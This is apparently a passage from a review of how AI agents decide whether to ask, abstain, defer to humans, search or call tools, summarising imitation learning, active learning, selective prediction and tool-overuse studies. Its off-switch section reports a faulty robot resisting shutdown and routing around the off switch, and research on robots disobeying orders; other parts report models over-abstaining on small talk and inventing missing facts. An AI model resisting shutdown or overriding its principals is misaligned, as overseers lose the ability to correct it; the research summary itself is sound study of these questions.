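*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses several copies of the learner, much as query by committee does. The expert acts if the copies' average action is too far from the expert's, or if the copies' actions vary too much. The second condition, called "doubt", worked better when each was tested separately. The first can miss unfamiliar situations, because a learner may match the expert there by luck. In a pendulum-balancing experiment, the doubt rule had no failures in 30 repetitions, while two versions of the other rule both had some.

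They report neither the number of interventions nor a success rate for the finished learner. They also did not aim to reduce the expert's work. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the expert supplies an action at every step, and the rule only determines whose action the robot carries out.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, add a condition for situations that are familiar but difficult, such as lowering a ring onto a peg. Their robot calls a person when either of two numbers is too high:

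- novelty, which is the variation among copies of the learner
- risk, which is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task by itself

The second number estimates this robot's success without help, which is close to what an agent needs for the threshold rule. The developer chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold so that about 1% of past situations exceed it.

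The table compares methods on the ring-and-peg task. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions. In HG-DAgger, a person watches constantly and decides when to step in. The human actions include the initial demonstrations.

| Method | Interventions in training | Human actions in training | Successes without help, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | none | 4,004 | 24 |
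| SafeDAgger | 334 | 4,227 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 3,683 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 4,392 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 3,623 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 5,242 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 6,840 | 73 |

SafeDAgger interrupted the person four times as often as ThriftyDAgger, yet its robot did no better than one that never called anyone. But ThriftyDAgger's interventions were about ten times as long, so its robot trained on far more human actions than any other. Part of its lead probably comes from the extra data. The amount of data can't explain all the differences in performance, because the risk-only version had more data than HG-DAgger and did worse.

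In a second study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. ThriftyDAgger interrupted them 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 22.1 interruptions and 3.0 tasks for SafeDAgger.

SafeDAgger uses a fixed threshold, so its learner calls the expert less as it improves. ThriftyDAgger recalculates its thresholds after each attempt to stay on budget, so a robot with a budget of 1% will keep calling at about that rate however well or badly it performs. That suits a supervisor with a fixed amount of time, but the drawback is that the number of calls doesn't depend on how much the robot still has to learn.

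In SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, the learner calls for help according to a separate rule based on its own state or likely mistakes, not by copying the demonstrator. But after the call, it still copies the demonstrator's action. If the experienced buyer takes over a seal order and the agent retrains on her choice without learning the plant's limit, it goes back to averaging over plants. Calling her teaches the agent how to recover from its mistakes, but not to ask for the limit.

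### Where active learning does badly

An active learning method is only worth using if it beats picking examples at random, which takes no extra work and gives a varied sample. Karamcheti and colleagues tried eight methods with five models on four sets of questions about photographs. None reliably beat random choice, and some did worse.

The cause was groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer. Some required reading a sign in the photograph, and some required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's bonnet stands for. Others had several right answers ("What is on the shelf?"). The models stayed uncertain about these questions however many labels they got, so the methods kept choosing them. When the researchers removed such questions from the pool, active learning needed fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. A label may therefore not help a learner even when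 it is uncertain about the answer.

**Poor early models** make the first scores unreliable because they have seen few labels. Karamcheti and colleagues varied the number of initial labels from 5% to 50% of the pool. The active learning methods did relatively better with more initial labels, but still didn't beat random choice. DAgger has a similar problem. Ross and colleagues note that early learners may visit situations a better learner would never reach, and in the Mario game much of the early data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

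**Near-duplicates** are a problem when a learner must ask several questions at once, for example if the managers prefer one email with ten questions. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) found that choosing the ten questions with the highest BALD scores tends to produce ten similar questions, and sometimes does worse than choosing at random. Suppose two plants are alike, and models A and B give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for both. Each question scores 0.53 bits alone, for a total of 1.06, but the two answers together provide only 0.74 bits about which model is right. The paper's method, also called BatchBALD, scores the batch as a whole, so the second question adds only 0.21 bits.

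BatchBALD takes a lot of computing, and *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) reports that it rarely works for batches of more than about five to ten points. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in which BatchBALD still picks the same point twice, in a region where the labels are noisy.

Recent results with language models are mixed. Most concern *preference learning*, in which a judge says which of two responses is better and the model trains on the verdicts. The learner can choose which pairs to send to the judge. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, using four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Choosing pairs by uncertainty instead of at random made judges prefer the trained model's responses almost no more often, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a pretrained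 model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

Active selection did prevent serious damage to a model's general abilities in some runs. When Oh and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless using random pairs, its benchmark scores fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge, but they did not fall with active selection. The differences were much smaller for stronger models. The study tried only one selection method, and larger models may behave differently.

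Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where their system matched or beat fixed ways of choosing responses with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. Their two new methods favour pairs in which one response looks much better than the other. An earlier method, which *CoAct* (2026) uses for comparison, instead picks the pairs whose order the model is most uncertain about. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that standard criteria from the design of experiments don't suit preference learning, and they needed fewer labels with criteria designed for it. So the most uncertain comparison may not be the best one to train on, and a developer should test any method against random choice before adopting it.

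### Asking to learn and asking to finish the job

An active learner asks questions to do better on later cases, while an agent at work mostly asks to get the current task right, so the same question can be useless for one purpose and useful for the other.

Both models predict 0.5 for the plant whose staff restock spares irregularly, so BALD scores a question about it at zero bits. But if the agent has to order a seal for that plant today, the manager's answer is worth $100 under the payoffs in the earlier example, because the manager can look at the shelf. For today's order, an answer about the plant where the models predict 0.9 and 0.1 is also worth $100, because those predictions average 50% too. An agent that used BALD to decide when to interrupt would ask about the second plant and guess about the first.

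An active learner can also skip any example. If oil rigs are too confusing, it can ask about something else, but an agent with an order for a rig has to deal with that order.

When an answer stays useful, its value for both purposes can be added together. Suppose a question costs $150 of the manager's time and the answer is worth $100 for one order. If the second plant's limit is permanent and the agent expects two more orders like this one, the answer is worth about $300 and the agent should ask. It may also learn which model to trust for similar plants. The first plant's answer will be out of date by the next order, so the agent should pay for faster delivery there instead of asking. This assumes that the agent saves what it learns, because a model that keeps no notes and gets no further training will have to ask again.

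Some of the methods carry over directly. An agent that sends a manager several questions can check that they don't overlap and leave out those that wouldn't affect any order it expects to place. Triggers developed for training can also work afterwards. When Hoque and colleagues let the trained robots call for help, the one trained with ThriftyDAgger completed all 20 trials with 27 calls in total, while the one trained with SafeDAgger completed 17 with 81 calls. The version of ThriftyDAgger that called only when it estimated a high risk made 12 calls and completed only 12 trials, perhaps because its estimates were unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where the full version would have called on novelty alone.

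## When to withhold an answer or hand the decision over

Sometimes an agent can't find out what it needs to know, for example because no document gives the seal's material or the manager is on a plane. The agent can still withhold its answer when its confidence is too low, which researchers call *selective prediction*, or let someone else decide.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and withholding the answer costs *c*. If the agent's most probable answer has a chance *p* of being right, the agent expects to lose 1 − *p* by answering and *c* by withholding. It should answer only if:

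*p* ≥ 1 − *c*

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

Say the agent has to enter an old seal's material on a form. A wrong entry costs $200 in returned parts, and a blank costs $20 because a technician has to go and look. Dividing both by $200 gives a blank a cost of *c* = 0.1, so the agent should enter a material only if it is at least 90% sure. If the technician works at another site and a blank costs $80, 60% is enough.

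Withholding an answer is usually worse than getting reliable help, so an agent should set a lower confidence threshold for withholding than for asking. In the earlier example, where a right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, the agent did best by asking whenever it was less than 90% sure. If its only alternative to answering is to stay silent, for 0 points, the threshold drops to 50%. An agent that is 70% sure should therefore ask if help is available and otherwise answer.

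### Coverage and risk

Developers often don't know *c*. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting *c* for an autopilot that disengages itself. They prefer to choose an acceptable error rate instead. *Coverage* is the share of cases a model answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes.

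Suppose the agent names the material of ten seals. Ranked from most to least confident, its sixth, ninth and tenth answers are wrong.

| Answers given | Coverage | Wrong | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 most confident | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 most confident | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 most confident | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

If the developer accepts a risk of 15%, the agent should give eight answers. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the risk would stay around 30% however many answers the agent withheld.

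Ten cases are too few to set a threshold safely. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm uses thousands of labelled examples, a target risk and a small permitted chance *δ* of missing the target:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the *m* answers above the threshold and the *k* mistakes among them. Then find the error rate *b* at which *k* or fewer mistakes would have a probability of only *δ*.
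3. If *b* is below the target, try a lower threshold, so that the model answers more. Otherwise try a higher one.

The second step solves this equation for *b*:

Σ C(*m*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*m* − *j*) = *δ*, summed over *j* from 0 to *k*

If none of 300 answers is wrong and *δ* = 5%, *b* is about 1%. The search takes about 13 attempts for 5,000 examples, and the algorithm divides *δ* equally among the attempts so that the guarantee holds for whichever threshold it selects.

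Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that got about 6.5% of all the photographs wrong. They set *δ* to 0.1%.

| Target risk | Coverage on new photographs | Risk on new photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

When the classifier withheld about a fifth of its answers, its error rate on the rest was about one seventh of its rate when it answered everything. Results depend heavily on how a model measures its confidence. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, a model that answered 60% of cases had an error rate of 10% on those answers when it used its highest output score as its confidence, and over 20% when it used how much its output varied as parts of the network were switched off at random.

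The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. It also covers only the average error rate, so an agent could meet a 1% target while getting 5% of silicone seals wrong and almost none of the others.

### Comparing the agent with its helper

Chow's rule treats the cost of not answering as fixed. If a person takes over, the outcome also depends on whether that person is right, as with the unreliable helper earlier. Let *q* be the person's chance of being right on the case and *c* the cost of handing it over, with the difference between a right and a wrong decision set to 1. The agent should defer if:

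*q* − *c* > *p*

Suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of being right and the expert has a 0.5 chance. An agent that defers whenever its chance is below 0.7 would hand this case over and make a mistake more likely, even if deferring carried no penalty. Now suppose the agent is at 0.9 and the expert is at 0.99. If deferring carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent should defer, even though it is well above 0.7.

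A real helper is better at some things than others. Suppose half the agent's cases concern seals and half customs codes, and an experienced buyer can take over at no cost.

| Case | Agent's chance | Buyer's chance | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seal | 0.6 | 0.95 | Buyer |
| Customs code | 0.6 | 0.5 | Agent |

Decisions are right 60% of the time if the agent always decides, 72.5% if it always defers to the buyer, and 77.5% if it defers only on seals. No threshold on the agent's confidence can produce that last result, because its confidence is the same in both rows. The agent needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty to compare its accuracy with the buyer's, but it can't determine who should decide from that estimate alone.

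To learn where the buyer does better, a developer needs records of her decisions alongside the right answers. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel called this problem *learning to defer* in 2018. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a training objective that, if minimised perfectly, makes the model defer exactly when the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

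The buyer's average accuracy can be misleading because cases that are hard for the agent may be hard for her too. She might be right on 90% of all orders but only 50% of those the agent wants to hand over. Copying how often another employee defers to her is no better, because that employee's *p* differs from the agent's, even though the buyer's *q* is the same.

### Asking when more than one action remains

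Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a metal bowl as well as the plastic one the person means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced a method for such cases, KnowNo. A language model assigns probabilities to several possible next actions, and the robot keeps those above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks for help.

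The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses examples with known right answers. Suppose a developer has 99 instructions, knows the right action for each and will accept a failure rate *ε* of 10%. She records the probability the model gave each right action, sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th as the threshold. With *n* examples, she would use the probability at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.

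If a new instruction comes from the same source, the probability assigned to its right action is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The right action therefore has at least a 90% chance of passing the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot goes ahead with it.

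KnowNo aims for a success probability of at least 1 − *ε* when the robot can ask a person for help. This requires the model to include the right action among its options, the person to choose correctly, and the robot to carry out the action properly. For a task with several steps, the developer has to calibrate on whole tasks.

The model's probabilities don't need to be calibrated. If they separate right actions from wrong ones poorly, the threshold falls, more actions pass it and the robot asks more often. But the guarantee is again an average, so if a fifth of instructions are ambiguous, a robot could reach 90% by succeeding on all the clear ones and only half of the ambiguous ones.

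Like other fixed confidence thresholds, this one doesn't account for the stakes. If two identical plastic bowls both passed it, the robot would ask which to use, even though the choice doesn't matter. A metal bowl with a confidence of 0.06 would fall below the threshold despite the risk of a fire.

*Robots That Ask For Help* concludes that its method, KnowNo, effectively lets robots ask for help when they need it. A later paper, *LBAP* (2024), treats KnowNo as a basic baseline and adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, to bring the robot's confidence closer to its real chance of success.

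### The off-switch game

An agent may also have reason to defer because it isn't sure what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain about her preferences. It has three options:

- act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off
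- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits, the human allows the action only when it is good for her, so the expected value is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. But the human's choice has to depend on how good the action is for her. If a power cut stopped half of all proposals at random, waiting would be worth only 0.1.

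In this example, when the robot's chance *p* of being right is above 0.5, waiting improves the expected value by 1 − *p*. If interrupting the human reduces the expected value by *c*, the robot should act without waiting when *p* > 1 − *c*, as in Chow's rule. A robot that is 95% confident should therefore act without waiting if *c* is above 0.05. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original result depends on human feedback being free.

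### Fallible humans and mistaken robots

A person who can switch off an AI agent can also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. As in the comparison with an expert, the human must make fewer mistakes than the robot would alone.

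When the stakes are unequal, the human may have to be far more reliable for deferring to be worthwhile. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. The assistant treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so it assigns a 90% probability to her wanting it. Booking at once is worth 40. Deferring is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences, but less than 40 if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. This threshold is low because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a correct one saves only 5.

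Neth also distinguishes deferring from asking. An assistant that hears the owner's answer but makes the decision itself can't expect to do worse than booking at once. But if there is a 2% chance that her answer is misleading, it would book even if she refused. That may be reasonable if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable, but it looks very bad if they aren't.

Programming errors can cause a similar problem. In a game from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), one robot in ten has a sign error in its goal. The faulty robot expects a large gain, whatever the human prefers, from an action that may lose the human 50 points, so it disobeys an order to shut down. Hard-coding obedience to that order solved the problem, but when Carey added a route that avoided the off switch, the faulty robot took it.

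In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied robots that use a human's orders to learn what she wants. They proved that always obeying is best only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of her does better by sometimes disobeying.

If a robot's model of a person leaves out something that person cares about, the robot disobeys too often. For example, a purchasing agent that models a manager's interest in price and delivery, but not in food safety, may treat an order for an expensive certified seal as a mistake. In a study by Milli and colleagues, adding irrelevant considerations to the robots' models made the robots more obedient. They conclude that developers should make robots err on the side of obedience while models of people remain unreliable.

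Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A robot with too little confidence became ineffective, so making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a good solution either.

Comparing *p*, *q* and *c* is therefore suitable for ordinary decisions, such as who picks a supplier, but is a risky way to decide whether to obey an order to stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that agents need to be uncertain about human preferences but should give shutdown commands strict priority over every other task.

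### Handing over what the agent knows

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In one example, an agent has some code to delete a user's files. The agent knows whether the code is for the old or the new operating system, but only the user knows which system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

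| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the user does best to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan without communication therefore includes acting without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational.

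If the agent can tell the user which code it has, she can allow only the matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. An agent that leaves the choice of supplier to the manager should therefore send what it has learned about each supplier along with the quotes. Partial communication never makes the expected result worse, but the best plan may then involve less deferral.

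### How well language models abstain

A language model has to recognise that it can't answer properly before it can withhold an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 that nobody could answer as posed. Some of these have false premises, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary fact. For example, one question asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Saying "I don't know", asking for clarification and pointing out the problem all counted as abstaining.

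Models abstained on almost all the questions in a set with no known answers, but on almost none in a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly any better than smaller ones at abstaining when they should. Instructions describing when to abstain helped.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

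The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and two reasoning models are a small sample, so the results may not apply to current models. Kirichenko and colleagues' results for the model Tülu 3, which they tested after each stage of its training, are more directly relevant to imitation. Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, and they suspect that the demonstrations included too few such questions.

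*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts and finds that a model's behaviour on these reliably predicts how it handles rare real ones. Questions that nobody can answer can therefore serve as an indirect test of whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

A model that abstains often may still abstain on the wrong questions. Moon put a version of Chow's rule in the prompt, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns *t*, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. The study tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from different stages of training.

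With *t* = 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention and instead lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to *t* even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right and they only had to compare two numbers.

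Larger models do better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models with such rules, and all four abstained more as *t* rose. But when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, they still scored lower than a model that abstains on every question.

A developer can instead use a separate program to compare the model's recalibrated confidence with the threshold *t*. Raising *t* then never leads to more answers. At *t* = 0.5, this method scored better than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line, but the recalibration had used the right answers to the test questions. At *t* = 0.75, it scored worse when Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another.

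Training or adjusting a model to abstain more can also make it withhold answers for no reason. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of shifting models' activations in a direction associated with abstaining. This raised abstention rates from 0–44% to 88–98% on three sets of questions where abstaining was appropriate, but also from 8–14% to 64–90% on small talk. One model responded to "what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation or context.

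### Choosing between asking, searching and acting

During a longer task, an agent has more options than answering or abstaining. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, studied four: asking the user, searching, making a change that the agent can undo, and making one that it can't. They saved simulated tasks at 1,036 points, tried each available option from the same point and let the agent finish the task. Then they scored each result:

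utility = success − (*λ* × interaction cost) − (*η* × critical error)

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation, and *λ* and *η* are penalties. An ordinary log records only the result of the option the agent took. This method also shows whether asking would have helped at a point where the agent acted.

No single option was best for every group of tasks, but always searching came close. In a comparison on saved decision points, it scored 0.007 below the best fixed option for each group. Always asking scored 0.165 below it, and always making irreversible changes scored 0.210 below it.

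Liu and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the best option and used it as a controller for an unchanged agent. When the controller could intervene throughout a task, it did so at 93% of decision points, and the agent's overall score fell by 0.071. They added a rule that returned control to the agent once the controller had suggested the same option three times in a row. The controller then intervened at 23% of points, and the score rose by 0.034.

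With the stopping rule, average scores on new kinds of tasks also rose by 0.022 to 0.058 for agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For the two smaller agents, the gains were within the margin of error across kinds of task. It is also unclear whether the controller's choices caused the gains, because the study did not establish an advantage over a fixed schedule that intervened about as often.

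The labels were also unreliable. When the researchers repeated the labelling three times, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Critical errors became more common in every separately reported evaluation of the controller with the stopping rule. None of the four options hands the whole decision to a person, so the study doesn't test whether doing so would have prevented those errors.

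## When to search or use a tool

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent that searched at every opportunity did nearly as well as one that used the best fixed option for each group of tasks. But searches take time and money, and some make the answer worse, so researchers have tried to get models to use tools only where the tools help.

### Toolformer and adaptive retrieval

Toolformer, an early attempt that Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, took its training labels from the model's own prediction errors. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, such as a calculator call just before a total. The researchers ran each call and kept it in the training data only if:

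(penalty without the result) − (penalty with the result) ≥ threshold

The penalty is the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, applied to the text after the call. "Without the result" means either no call or a call with its result left out, whichever gives the lower penalty.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the text reads "thirty seals at $14.65 cost $439.50". If the calculator raises the model's probability for the total from 5% to 90%, the penalty falls by 2.9, from 3.0 to 0.1, and the call is kept. For "two seals at $10 cost $20", the probability might rise from 90% to 97%, which lowers the penalty by only 0.07, so the call is discarded.

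If the model were better at multiplication, the first call would have been dropped too. The labels therefore depend on what this model can't do, whereas a model that copies the bookkeeper's use of a calculator learns what she can't do. The labels go out of date if the model improves. The test also measures how well the model predicts existing text, which is not quite the same as how well an agent completes a task.

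In *adaptive retrieval*, the system searches when the model's confidence drops during writing. In FLARE, a 2023 method by Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues, the model drafts its next sentence. If any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, the system searches for relevant documents and the model rewrites the sentence. An agent that drafts "the seal is made of nitrile rubber" but gives "nitrile" a probability of only 0.3 would look up the material before continuing. Adaptive-RAG, from 2024, instead trains a small separate model to sort questions into those that need no search, one search or several.

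These methods inherit the weaknesses of the confidence signals they use. A token can have a low probability because the same fact can be worded in several ways, and a model can repeat the same mistake with high confidence. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also points out that these methods use uncertainty as a proxy for whether to search. A model may be very unsure of something that the search engine can't find either.

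### Counting needless calls

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define a *tool overuse rate*:

overuse rate = *α* × *β*

Here *α* is the model's success rate without tools, and *β* is the share of those successes on which it still uses a tool when one is available. A model that gets 80% of questions right without tools and uses a tool on half of those has an overuse rate of 40%.

On a set of school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a rate above 50%. With tools, the models also got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. Qian and colleagues then gave 50 problems that needed no tools to two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent used its file system 35 times, sometimes to save results it had already saved. AgentGPT called its code-writing tool 16 times, at least once after it had produced the answer.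 Both took about ten times as long as the underlying GPT model did alone.

The overuse rate is hard to use for comparing models. If a model uses a tool on every question, its overuse rate equals its success rate without tools, so a better model that also always uses tools looks worse. A model that never uses tools has a perfect overuse rate of 0, however many mistakes it makes.

To reduce overuse, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o divide questions into steps and mark which steps needed a tool. They then trained five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the marked steps. The models used tools 24% less and performed over 37% better. But all five learned from the same labels, which reflect what is hard for language models in general, even though the largest model presumably needs help with fewer steps than the smallest.

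### Over-searching and tokens per correctness

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of 1,188 questions. Half have no proper answer, so the right response is to abstain. They are unanswerable for the same kinds of reasons as in *AbstentionBench*, such as a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or a missing detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

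The nine models in the main comparison were GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi K2, two versions of Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Hermes 3 3B. All are at least a year old. Each could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
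| Tokens per correctness | 382 | 765 |

Searching helped models with answerable questions but also made them less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. Most of the drop in abstention came from Hermes 3, the weakest model, which abstained on only 27.5% of unanswerable questions when it could search. The average abstention rate for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because people mostly write down what they know. For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents models retrieved gave any sign that there was no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every retrieved document gave such a sign, but less than 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer.

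*Tokens per correctness* is the average computing cost of each correct response, including correct abstentions:

tokens per correctness = Σ (*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) / number of correct responses

For each question, *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* is the number it reads and *s* is the number of searches. Suppose an agent answers ten questions, writing 200 tokens and reading 400 for each. It searches on five of them, and each search returns 1,000 more tokens to read. Each question adds 300 to the total and each search adds 750, so the total is 10 × 300 + 5 × 750 = 6,750. If eight responses are correct, the score is 6,750 / 8, or about 844. If three of the searches didn't affect whether the responses were correct, leaving them out would lower the score to about 563.

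The weights are meant to reflect market prices, which Xie and colleagues give as $0.15 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million written and $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as writing about 8,300 tokens, not the 500 implied by the weights. The measure therefore considerably understates the cost of searching.

A rising score also doesn't prove that the extra searches cost too much. With search, o4-mini's overall accuracy rose from 57.4% to 61.2% and its tokens per correctness from 722 to 1,020. That is about 5,500 extra tokens for each additional correct response, or a third of a cent at the prices above. Even if all of those tokens represented searches at full price, the cost would be under six cents, which is less than a correct answer about a pump seal is worth. Xie and colleagues accept that the right amount of searching depends on the use, and that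 medicine and law justify more of it than casual conversation does.

There is clearer evidence that additional searches bring diminishing returns. In a separate test, o4-mini's accuracy was 57.4% with no searches allowed, 59.9% with one and 60.9% with three. Allowing up to nineteen did not improve accuracy further, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens used per correct response.

Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches were necessary. They took questions that six of the models had handled correctly, cut off the later searches and made the model respond with what it had. The models had averaged 0.620 searches per question, and 0.364 would have been enough. This method can detect only over-searching, because it leaves out questions a model got wrong, including any that one more search would have fixed. It also relies on hindsight, since a model that has found the right answer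 may still have good reason to confirm it.

### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

Wu and colleagues separate two things that the overuse rate combines. A model has a *true need* for a tool on a question if its answer without the tool isn't good enough. The tool's *true utility* is how much it changes the score:

utility = score with the tool − score without it

The researchers ran each question without the tool, with the tool, and with the model choosing whether to use it. They also measured what the model seemed to believe. Its *perceived need* is whether it says it needs help when asked, and its *perceived utility* is whether it calls the tool.

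In one task, seven models described 500 people, products and other subjects taken from real chat logs, and another model graded each description for factual accuracy. The table shows four of the seven, and the figures in brackets are the share of questions on which each model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
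| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the ideal policy but gained nothing from it, apparently because it searched on the wrong questions. Part of the gap is luck, because the last column takes the better of two answers and GPT-5.5's answers vary between attempts even under the same conditions. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, although each would have done best by searching on just over half the questions.

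Unnecessary searches often made answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B did well without search on 150 of the subjects, and searching lowered its score on 32% of those. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, it described the colour accurately. When it searched, the results were about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, so it described the club instead and made several mistakes.

A model can also need a tool but be unable to use it correctly. Llama 3.2 3B got 17% of a set of multiplications right by itself. When given a calculator, it used it every time and got none right.

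The models' reported needs didn't reliably match their actual needs or their behaviour. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. It also overestimated its needs in some cases and underestimated them in others, so it made some useless calls and missed some useful ones.

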